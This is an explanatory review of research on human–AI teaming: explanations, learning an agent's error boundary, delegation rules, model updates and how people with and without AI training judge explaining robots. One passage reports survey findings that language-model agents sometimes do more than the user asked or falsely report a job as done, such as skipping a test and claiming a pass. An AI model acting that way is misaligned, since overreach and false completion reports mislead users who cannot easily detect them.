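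*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested people who used an AI agent's recommendations to diagnose spacecraft faults. They performed significantly worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, and the most detailed explanations were particularly effective in those cases. This fits the calculation above, since a person who is more likely to make a mistake has more to gain from reading an explanation.

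People working with a moving spacecraft have less time to read explanations than people making a diagnosis. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a dynamic simulator and examined performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in the same task. This design addresses a weakness of the Minecraft research, which measured awareness in one group of people and performance in another, and so could not show whether the people who understood the agent best also worked best with it.

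### Showing people what the agent believes about them

The Minecraft experts did worse when they could see what the agent thought they were doing. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this kind of information in a simpler game, with 279 online participants in the final analysis. The person walked to one of four work stations. The agent had to infer which one, collect the matching tool and bring it there. Teams did better the fewer steps they took.

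The agent first gave each of the four stations an equal probability. When the person moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all four to add up to 1. Suppose the person's first step leads away from stations 1 and 2. Their probabilities fall from 25 percent to about 2.4 percent each, and those of stations 3 and 4 rise to about 47.6 percent each. The agent committed to a station only once that station's probability passed 95 percent. Until then, it moved in a direction that suited both likely stations, or waited if there was none.

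This rule makes some routes better than others, even when they are equally long. If a person starts with a step that shows whether they are heading for station 3 or station 4, the agent can set off sooner than if they leave that turn until the end. Seeing which stations the agent still considers possible should help people discover this.

One group could see those stations at all times, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third could not see them. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps (p = 0.965) or the time they took (p = 0.928), and the information did not significantly increase workload (p = 0.235). Attention is therefore a less convincing explanation here than in Minecraft, although Amitai and colleagues suggest that people may have been briefly overloaded in ways a questionnaire at the end would miss. Perhaps people could already learn most of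 what they needed by watching the agent move. People's experience with AI was not significantly related to their performance or satisfaction.

Amitai and colleagues conclude that the information improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the evidence is weak. Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The researchers based their conclusion on people's written comments, which they sorted into themes with ChatGPT and then checked. In the group without the information, 36 percent expressed confusion about the agent's behaviour. In the group that always had it, 49 percent described deliberately trying to influence the agent, for example by coaxing it towards a toolbox. These comments suggest that people with the information better understood how to steer the agent, although their attempts did not save any steps.

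Other research also supports the claim about perception. Amitai and colleagues cite a study of remote manipulation in which people trusted robots more and found them better to work with when the robots shared their intentions, but performance did not significantly improve. Another study they cite found a similar increase in trust without better results.

### Explaining after the mission

Explanations given after the work is over cannot distract anyone from it. In after-action reviews, military teams go through recordings of a mission, look for errors and decide whether each came from perception, decision-making or execution. Medical teams do something similar after simulated emergencies. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, adapted the method for a person and an agent. Paleja is one of the researchers, and the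 task is again to build a house in Minecraft with an agent based on the one from 2021.

The tool plays recordings of the person's and the agent's views side by side. Marks on the timeline show where the agent made a decision, so the person can jump to the moments when its behaviour changed. The person can also type questions to GPT-4, a language model, which is given a description of the agent's policy, a log of events and the time at which the person paused the recording, but not the video itself.

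Suppose the person notices that the agent kept chopping wood after they had enough for the whole house. They can pause the video there and ask which phase of its policy the agent was in. If they learn that it was still in a phase that requires wood and that it changes phase as the house nears completion, they can place more blocks early in the next round. A status phrase during the game would have shown only that the agent was chopping wood, which they could already see.

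A review has its own drawbacks. It can't prevent a mistake in the mission that has just ended, and people have to remember what they learned until the next one. The language model may also describe the log incorrectly. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier system that used a language model to explain a robot's logs, and its explanations were clear but not consistently accurate.

Gu and colleagues have built the tool and proposed an experiment to test it. People would build a house three times, with or without a review after each round. The researchers might also add random faults to the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people could work out why it behaved oddly. That would be a demanding test of a person's mental model, since the same strange action can come from a bad decision or from a good decision based on faulty perception. The experiment would need another group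 that gets live explanations to show whether explaining during the work helps people more than reviewing it afterwards.

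## Knowing an agent's faults and deciding who does which task

The Minecraft agent helped consistently, so the builders never had to decide whether to use it. Players in a StarCraft II study had to make that decision because their agent failed in about a third of its battles. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the study, which was part of the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

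Two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemy creatures. The player could control both groups or hand one to the agent. Each marine that survived a wave earned 20 points, and an undamaged supply depot earned 100.

The researchers had planted hidden faults in the agents. When a certain combination of positions, health or numbers of units came up, the agent stopped attacking and moved its marines towards the enemy. One fault took effect when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

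Players first defended the base alone, then with the agent, both before and after studying explanations of its behaviour. A review tool let them replay a game, select any of the agent's actions and read what had led to it, such as the marines' health or the number of enemies in the top half of the map. After using the tool, players understood the agent better and scored higher. They used the agent more when it was going to do well and less when it was going to fail.

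Players who understood the bottom-left fault often worked around it by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of that quarter, so that the agent kept fighting. The fault occurred only when two conditions were both met, so removing either one prevented it. Someone who knew only that the agent failed in one wave out of three could not have worked around it this way.

The explanations came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, although the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. They also built the faults from things a player could see and count, so these faults were easier to explain than many real ones.

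### Faults that people reject and faults that nobody can state

The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, which sometimes made it harder for them to understand the agent. They were used to commercial games, where computer opponents rarely do anything absurd, so some called the agent terrible after a few failures and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail like that. Some thought the agent was scared of big enemies. Players also credited the agent with elaborate tactics when it was following a simple habit, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

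To correct these ideas, the researchers had players read explanations aloud and say what each one meant. They also showed clear examples of the agent doing well next to clear examples of it failing. Players probably needed this contrast because a replay of a failure alone is consistent with many theories, including that the agent is useless.

Some agents' faults are hard to describe in a way that a person can use. The same team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player avoids enemies while covering a board. It played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. But its score fell sharply when the researchers made trivial changes, such as marking part of the board as already visited or even removing enemies. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar screens and had no general rule for unfamiliar ones. Its partner could learn that it fails on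 unfamiliar screens, but would have trouble judging which screens are unfamiliar to a neural network.

### How people learn an error boundary

The bottom-left fault is part of the agent's error boundary. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function f(x) that is true if the AI is right in situation x and false if it is wrong. A person's mental model is a function m(x) that is true if the person trusts the AI in that situation. The person accepts a mistake when m(x) is true and f(x) is false, and does work the AI would have done correctly when m(x) is false and f(x) is true.

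The researchers used an online game about an assembly line to test how people learn a boundary. An AI adviser named Marvin suggested whether each object was defective. The worker could accept the suggestion or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right. The true answers were random, so nobody could get better at judging the objects. To earn money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

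One worker's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After an expensive mistake, the worker stopped accepting suggestions about small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker later learned to reject those too, then made a mistake on a red one, and only treated all small circles alike after about 45 rounds. The worker's early model of Marvin's errors was too narrow, but a model can also be too broad. Someone who rejects every suggestion about a small object, for instance, misses easy earnings on small squares.

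Workers scored higher when the boundary was simple, such as when Marvin failed on one combination (red squares) rather than on either of two (red squares and small circles). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because each mistake then had more possible explanations.

Consistency mattered too. The researchers varied how often Marvin failed on the objects inside the described group and outside it. The payoffs imply the following average values for accepting a suggestion:

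| Errors inside the group | Errors outside it | Value of accepting inside | Value of accepting outside | Did workers learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Hardly at all |

In the last version, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout the game. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to errors on both sides of the boundary, which make any single mistake a poor clue to where the boundary is. The payoffs may also have contributed, because a worker who accepted every suggestion outside the group earned only a cent per object on average, which left little reward for getting the boundary right.

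The study had 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. Marvin also only gave advice. An agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row can fail long after the decision that caused it, so its partner may not know which situation led to the error.

People often don't change their stated expectations of an AI, even after immediate feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI help on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of trials, the estimate did not change.

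Some of these unchanged estimates are reasonable. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80 percent of the time and believes this as firmly as if they had seen ten trials. One more success should raise the estimate only to 9/11, or about 82 percent, and few people would bother to report so small a change. A failure should lower it to 8/11, or about 73 percent. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that people may change their minds slightly without changing the number they report, so an unchanged estimate does not prove that they learned nothing.

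### The delegation rule

In principle, someone who knows an agent's error boundary can easily divide the work by giving the agent a task whenever its expected result in that situation is better than their own. The aircraft crews who left weapon identification to their tougher partner applied a version of this rule.

An agent and a person might face two kinds of task that come up equally often. The agent gets 95 percent of one kind right and 50 percent of the other. The person gets 80 percent of each right.

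| Who does the work | First kind | Second kind | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the agent | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Always the person | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent does the first kind, person the second | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Someone who knows only the averages will compare the agent's 72.5 percent with the person's 80 percent and never use the agent. Knowing the boundary raises the team's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, although neither partner has become any better at the work. The gain depends on the agent being uneven. An agent that got 78 percent of both kinds right would have a higher average, but it would never beat the person, so the team could do no better than 80 percent.

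Doing a task oneself also takes time and effort, which the table ignores. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, add these costs. They set the value of a correct result at 1, the penalty for a mistake at β and the cost of doing the task oneself at λ. If the agent is right with probability p and the person with probability a, delegating has an expected value of p − (1 − p)β. Doing the task oneself has an expected value of a − (1 − a)β − λ. Delegating is at least as good when

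p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

With a at 0.8, λ at 0.2 and β at 1, the person should delegate whenever the agent is at least 70 percent likely to be right. If a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good (β = 9), the threshold rises to 78 percent, close to the person's own accuracy. If the task is so tedious that λ is 0.8, and a mistake is only as bad as a success is good (β = 1), the threshold falls to 40 percent, and the person should delegate even tasks that the agent gets right only half the time.

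The formula assumes that the person knows p for each situation. In the paper, p is the confidence that the AI reports, and the person takes it at face value. If an agent doesn't report its confidence, or reports it inaccurately, people have to estimate p from what they know of the agent's error boundary.

Bansal and colleagues also used the rule to train AI models for teamwork, accepting more errors on cases that the person would handle. On an artificial data set, one model's accuracy fell from 85.8 to 69.3 percent, but the team's average reward rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real data sets, including credit decisions and hospital deaths, the reward the team actually earned fell. The researchers simulated the human partner and had it follow the rule perfectly. The experiments show that the most accurate model is not always the best partner, but they do not show that this training method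 reliably produces a better one.

Druce and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their work with players, that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

### When an update moves the boundary

An update can raise an agent's average accuracy and still make the team worse. Suppose a new version of the agent in the example gets 70 percent of the first kind of task right and 90 percent of the second. Its average rises from 72.5 to 80 percent, but its partner still divides the work in the old way:

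| | Agent's average | Team average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: agent does the first kind | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| After the update: agent still does the first kind | 80% | 75% |
| After the partner adjusts: agent does the second kind | 80% | 85% |

The team's result drops by 12.5 points at first. It stays below the old level even after the person learns the new boundary, because the new agent is less uneven and so adds less to what the person can already do.

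Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect of updates with the Marvin game. Workers played 150 rounds, and some received an update after the 75th that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. For some of them the update was compatible, meaning that Marvin's remaining errors were a subset of its old ones. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For others the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Workers with the compatible update scored higher than workers whose Marvin never changed, while those with the incompatible update scored lower.

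The researchers measure compatibility as the share of an old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100, and the new one is right on 85, including only 65 of the original 80. The new model's compatibility is 65/80, or 81 percent. Its partner will see 15 errors in cases where experience with the old model has taught them to expect none.

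Ordinary training does not protect compatibility. In one test, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples to predict hospital deaths, then trained another on 5,000. The second model was better overall, but its compatibility with the first was only 40 percent. This is probably an extreme case, because few real updates involve such a big increase in training data. The researchers also tried adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. This improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

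If developers don't want to accept that tradeoff, they can at least tell users what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the problem is worst for users who already know a system well and trust it. Their results drop after an update and recover as they revise their mental models. If they can't see how the system's reasoning has changed, they may take longer to recover and make avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

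### Telling people where an AI fails

Developers often know about a weakness long before they can fix it, because retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce others. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose telling users about such weaknesses through behaviour descriptions. A behaviour description states how well an AI performs on a particular type of case, without explaining why. An example is "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

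The study had 225 online participants, who each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer for each item, and some also saw descriptions of two groups of items that the AI often got wrong. In the review task, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Of the 30 items, 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of those right. It got only two of five right in one of the weak groups and one of five in the other.

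| Task | People with descriptions compared with people working alone |
|---|---|
| Fake reviews | More accurate (p < 0.001) |
| Satellite images | No significant difference |
| Birds | More accurate (p = 0.048) |

People with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers, so the evidence for descriptions is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Descriptions helped most clearly with two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes, and adding descriptions removed that harm.

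In the review task, descriptions did not help people at all on the two groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues think that people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know what to do about it. There were only two possible answers, so if an AI is right 20 percent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on both weak groups and accepted it on ordinary reviews would have got 26 of the 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always accepted it. On average, every group of participants got fewer than 22 right. A description such as "for reviews like this one, choose the opposite of the AI's answer" might have worked better than a percentage.

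The researchers wanted the descriptions to be actionable, simple and limited to common or serious faults. They also noticed that people who had the descriptions tended to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. This may be because an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few known groups than when they seem random. People's ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly, so a survey would not have shown whatever effect the descriptions had.

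### Choosing episodes that reveal a fault

A percentage can convey the faults of an AI that classifies images, but a driving agent's faults are easier to show than to state. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies people who supervise such an agent and can take over for a while. Each takeover has a downside, so it is worthwhile only if the person would do enough better than the agent in that time to outweigh it. For example, taking over from an agent that changes lanes pointlessly on an empty road gains almost nothing, even though the agent is driving badly.

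The researchers wanted to pick a few recorded episodes to show viewers so they could learn when to step in. Their software scored a set of episodes by training a simple model on that set alone and measuring how well the model predicted the agent's actions in other episodes. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the software started with random sets and repeatedly combined the best ones. The method assumes that episodes useful for training a model to imitate the agent will also help a person learn to predict it.

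To test this, the researchers gave a highway-driving agent a fault. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only brake. Participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw pairs of driving clips that stopped partway and chose the clip in which they would take over from the agent. Among the 160 participants, those who had seen the high-scoring set chose better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem.

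The result shows that the choice of episodes matters, but not how much seeing episodes helped, because every participant saw some. Only five of the ten questions had a right answer. In each of those five, one clip stopped just before the agent drove badly, so participants, unlike a real supervisor, didn't have to decide when to step in.

A pilot study of the approach found that if a set of episodes included a collision, people tended to match it with an agent that crashed, whatever else the episodes showed about the agent's speed or lane changes. The passengers who watched six crashes and near-crashes drew similarly broad conclusions. A summary chosen to reveal a fault may therefore need to include some ordinary driving, so that viewers can see when the fault does not occur.

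### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People who know nothing about an agent's error boundary may assume that it fails on the tasks they find hard. But generative AI often fails at something simple and succeeds at something difficult, which researchers call a jagged frontier. An error on an easy task might discourage people from using the tool for hard ones, just as people judge a language model's other abilities from a single answer.

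*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 US adults reacted to such errors. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, writing their own prompts and earning $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules made it best for people to bid what they thought the chance was worth, so someone who expected a 70 percent chance of success and did not mind risk would bid $0.35.

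| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that the success rate would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, as the researchers expected. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, although the change in success rate alone would justify a fall of 20 cents. People may have doubted their own prompts or disliked the risk, which would explain why even those who saw nine successes bid so little.

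Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones ($0.23 compared with $0.25, p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues conclude that people may not mind uneven abilities (a "jagged frontier") in themselves, and suggest that people care more about how clearly they can tell what an agent can and can't do. For example, people don't object to a calculator that can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation, because they know what it can do.

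These averages don't show whether errors on easy tasks change reliance on hard ones. Suppose one group learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams and bid high only for complex ones, while the other learned the opposite. Their average bids could be the same, even though both groups had learned which diagrams the tool handles well and were delegating accordingly. The averages would also be the same if everyone ignored difficulty and just counted failures. Comparing each group's bids for simple and complex diagrams would distinguish these possibilities.

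The one exception was among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than people who often followed AI news and had seen the same easy failures. Perhaps people who follow AI have already heard that it makes silly mistakes. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and following the news is not the same as having an AI background, so the pattern needs a separate test.

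The participants, like Marvin's partners, could see every failure, but people who delegate longer jobs to today's language-model agents often can't. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, such as doing more than the user asked or falsely reporting that a job is done. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, and users who had never experienced a particular failure thought it harder to notice than those who had.

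These are people's judgements, not a test of what they would detect. But if the judgements are right, users learn little from experience about the most important part of an agent's error boundary. A user who never discovers that an agent skipped a test and reported a pass will count the job as a success and be more willing to delegate the next one.

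## Three robots judged by people with and without an AI background

How people respond to an explanation may depend on what they already know about AI. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) raised this possibility after a case study in which people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others, mainly in how confident they were in the system and how understandable they found it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared two such groups directly in *The Who in XAI* (explainable AI). Students taking an AI course and online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming ranked three robots that acted identically but explained their actions differently. One robot showed only raw numbers. Few students could interpret them, but many still took them as a sign of intelligence.

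### One policy, three ways of explaining it

Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a dome on another planet. Their only food was in a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and only a robot could fetch it. Participants could watch each robot on video but not control it.

The three robots followed the same recorded sequence of actions, produced by a single agent that had learned Q-values (estimates of future reward) for its actions. Only the text on the screen differed:

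| Robot | What appeared on the screen | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A reason for the action, in everyday language | Software that writes plausible, human-sounding reasons |
| Announcing | The action alone, such as "I will move right" | A fixed phrase triggered by the action |
| Numerical | The Q-values for the current situation | The agent's own estimates |

Participants knew the robots only as A, B and C. Nobody told them that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action.

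Each person watched six videos, which showed every robot both succeeding and failing. They then ranked the robots, with no ties, by how understandable, intelligent and friendly each robot was, how confident they were in its ability to do the job, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. They explained every ranking in writing.

The 96 students were undergraduates at a large US university who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces Q-values. The other group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and could take part only if they reported having no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-question test of programming and AI, the students averaged 4.73 and the online workers 0.91.

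The published paper reports 83 online workers, but another version reports 53 with the same p-values. The standard errors in Ehsan and colleagues' appendix fit 53 better, so the evidence about people without an AI background may come from fewer than 83 people.

### How the two groups ranked the robots

In this table, "level" means that the difference was not statistically significant:

| Scale | Students with an AI background | Online workers without one |
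|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasoning, then announcing, then numerical | Reasoning and announcing level, numerical last |
| Confidence | Reasoning first, the other two level | Reasoning and announcing level, numerical last |
| Intelligence | Reasoning, then numerical, then announcing | All three level |
| Friendliness | Reasoning, then announcing, then numerical | Reasoning, then announcing, then numerical |
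| Second chance | Reasoning first, the other two level | Reasoning and announcing level, numerical last |

Students put the reasoning robot first on every scale. The online workers ranked it significantly above the announcing robot only for friendliness.

Ehsan and colleagues also combined all five scales in a regression. Across both groups, the reasoning robot had 5.5 times the announcing robot's odds of a higher rank, and the announcing robot had 2.66 times the numerical robot's odds. The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the reasoning robot. But the online workers had 1.99 times the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and the students had 2.15 times the online workers' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher.

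The regression coefficients imply roughly how often each robot came first or last, which is easier to picture than odds ratios. The columns don't add up to exactly 100 percent because the regression only approximates the rankings.

| Robot | Students: first | Students: last | Online workers: first | Online workers: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 66% | 8% | 62% | 9% |
| Announcing | 20% | 39% | 33% | 25% |
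| Numerical | 14% | 51% | 7% | 69% |

The announcing robot avoided last place about 61 percent of the time among students (odds of roughly 1.5 to 1) and 75 percent of the time among online workers (about 3 to 1). Dividing the second odds by the first gives the ratio of 1.99.

Students liked the numerical robot least, ranking it last about half the time, so the ratio of 2.15 means only that they ranked it higher than the online workers did. The two ratios also largely describe the same difference. Because ties were not allowed and both groups ranked the reasoning robot similarly, anyone who ranked the announcing robot higher usually had to rank the numerical one lower.

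Students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the announcing robot (p = 0.002) but considered it more intelligent (p = 0.011). This was the only scale on which either group ranked the numerical robot significantly above the announcing one. The groups did not differ significantly in where they placed the numerical robot for intelligence, but they did differ in where they placed it relative to the announcing robot (p = 0.014). The students' preference may therefore reflect a low opinion of the bare announcements as much as admiration for the numbers.

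### Numbers as material for diagnosis

Many students assumed that a robot that displays numbers must be using an algorithm. One student could not follow the numerical robot's method but took its "mathematical calculations" as evidence that it had one. The same student saw no sign of decision-making in the announcing robot. The same algorithm controlled all three robots, so the numbers were not evidence that one was smarter than another.

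A small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. They were right, and anyone who also knew which number belonged to which action could have predicted every move. Even fewer guessed that the numbers came from a system of rewards. Another student thought that the robot "clearly had an algorithm that worked" but "did not know what it was going to do in the future". A confidence scale might not distinguish this student from someone who understands the robot, but a prediction test probably would.

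Students hoped to use the numbers for diagnosis, which means finding out why an agent failed so that someone can fix it. They expected to be able to debug the robot with the numbers, or to find patterns in them with pen and paper. One wrote that an engineer wants to fix things, and that numbers can be manipulated in a way that language can't.

Even with labels, Q-values would not have been enough for this. Suppose the robot steps right and a boulder hits it. Its Q-values were 8.1 for right, 7.9 for forward and 3.0 for left. An engineer can see that right narrowly beat forward, but the same numbers fit several explanations:

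- The robot failed to detect the boulder, so it needs a better sensor.
- Its designers set the penalty for a collision too low, so they need to change the rewards.
- It had rarely met this arrangement of boulders in training, so it needs more practice.
- It judged the risk correctly and was unlucky, so nothing needs fixing.

The agent's learning method, Q-learning, discards the information that would distinguish these cases. After each action, the agent updates its estimate as follows:

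new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the old estimate is 6, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. If the agent loses 1 point but reaches a situation worth 10, the reward plus the discounted future value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the estimate rises to 6.2. The estimate also rises to 6.2 if the agent earns 8 points and the task ends. The agent stores only the 6.2, so nobody can tell from it which of the two happened.

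The students' hope was still partly reasonable. In the Oregon experiment, Q-values split by type of reward helped eight people discover that the agent exaggerated the danger of harming its friends. Several students also said only that the numbers would be useful if they could understand them, and a working engineer would have labels, code and training records to help interpret them. The students' faith is harder to defend where they treated numbers they could not read as evidence about the robot. One thought the robot deserved another chance because it had given "mathematical evidence of its moves".

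### Confirmation that the robot does what it says

One online worker thought the numerical robot was intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. Ehsan and colleagues describe both the students and the online workers as having unwarranted faith in numbers. Students tended to think they would eventually be able to use the numbers, while some online workers took them as a sign of an intelligence greater than their own.

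On the four scales other than intelligence, however, the online workers ranked the numerical robot last. Many preferred the announcing robot because they could check its words against its movements. One was reassured that it never said it was going right and then went down. Some also took its brevity as a sign that it knew what it was doing.

Ehsan and colleagues included the announcements as a neutral comparison and did not expect anyone to value them as explanations. But it is sensible to want this kind of confirmation from a partner, and a short status phrase helped the slower Minecraft builders.

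Viewers could easily miss that a match between the robot's words and its movement did not mean the decision was good. The robot's action triggered each phrase, so the two would have matched even if the robot had displayed "I will move right" and then moved right into lava. On a real robot, such a message could still reveal a steering fault.

To diagnose a failure, an engineer needs a record of what the agent detected and expected, but a person working alongside the robot may have no time to read one. A display that suits one of them can therefore be useless to the other.

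### Faith in fluent reasons

The reasoning robot's popularity needs as much caution as the faith in numbers, because the study can't separate the appeal of the robot's reasons from the appeal of its personality. Besides giving reasons, its messages were longer, more varied and funnier than the other robots' messages. One was "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" Participants in both groups said it felt like a friend, and some students took its long explanations as evidence of complex thought.

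The reasons may not have described the agent's decisions accurately either. The software generated them as if a human had performed each action and were thinking aloud. If the reason given for moving right is to avoid a boulder, a viewer would expect the robot to go straight ahead when there is no boulder, but its Q-values might favour right anyway. Participants did not have to make such predictions, so the study did not test whether the reasons misled them.

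*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) shows that people can make more mistakes with the type of explanation they prefer. Its 30 participants preferred language explanations to decision trees and to maps of important features. They worked faster with language than with decision trees, but made significantly more mistakes in a row (p = 0.001). They performed the task better with language than with feature maps, so language was a reasonable overall choice in that task, though not the most accurate on every measure.

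### What the comparison can support

The study is good evidence that the two groups judged the same displays differently, but much weaker evidence that AI training caused the difference. The researchers could not assign people to an AI background at random, and the students also knew how to program, while the online workers did not. A preference for numbers could come from programming, mathematics or whatever led someone to choose a technical degree. According to the published paper, the groups were similar in age and education and everyone used a smartphone and laptop daily, which rules out some simpler explanations. A third group, such as statistics students who have never studied AI, would help to separate the remaining explanations.

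Because Ehsan and colleagues left out the labels, their study also can't show whether people with an AI background make better use of technical detail they can interpret. An engineer who opens a robot's log normally knows what each column means. The study instead tested what people assume about a display they can't interpret.

The results may also be out of date. The paper first circulated in 2021, before chatbots were common, and Ehsan and colleagues say that the numerical robot's output looked the most like AI. Someone who now talks to a language model every day might associate AI with fluent prose and be less impressed by a row of numbers.

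The weak trend towards lower quiz scores among some aircraft partners with AI experience could easily have a different cause from the misplaced confidence seen here, though the two results may look alike. Those partners had read about the agent or practised with it, and the students here had done neither.

A stronger experiment would give labelled numbers to half of each group and unlabelled numbers to the other half. Everyone would then try to predict the robot's next move and find the cause of a failure. The second task could follow *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which asked 70 people, about half of whom received explanations, to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had led to its unexpected action.

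A study would also test the value of the numbers more fairly if it explained them first. *xSRL* (2024) explained Q-values to participants in everyday language before asking them about an agent's likely actions. The agent also had separate values for completing its task and for risk, so people could ask which of the two led to a decision.

### Remedies for misplaced faith

Ehsan and colleagues suggested several remedies but did not test them. One is to give a person a reason in words first, then the option to see the Q-values. A student might then notice how little the numbers add. This would work only if the reason were accurate, since a fluent but false one could make the numbers look more meaningful than they are.

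*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested a related combination of charts and text with 128 online participants. Everyone saw seven technical charts, such as a heat map of a suspected fault on a circuit board, both with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts.

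The study doesn't show whether people understood more, because they only rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the model works". It also didn't test whether they trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. The text sometimes promoted the tool, too. Readers of the circuit board explanation learned that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, which is a good reason to trust the tool but doesn't help them read this particular map. The result shows that words make numbers and charts more agreeable, whereas Ehsan and colleagues wanted words that would make people more critical of them.

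Another of their remedies is to interrupt people's first impressions with a prompt or a delay, so that they stop to ask what a number really means. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this some support, finding that explanations that gave both the strengths and weaknesses of an AI's answer reduced people's trust in wrong answers. Constant interruptions would be tiring, however, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that people are less satisfied when a system constantly makes them think hard.

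They also propose training that shows each group its own mistake. Students could practise with robots whose numbers are wrong, while people who are impressed by output they can't read could see examples in which it is gibberish. They recommend that AI courses teach students to question quantitative evidence and to consider how other people will use their systems.

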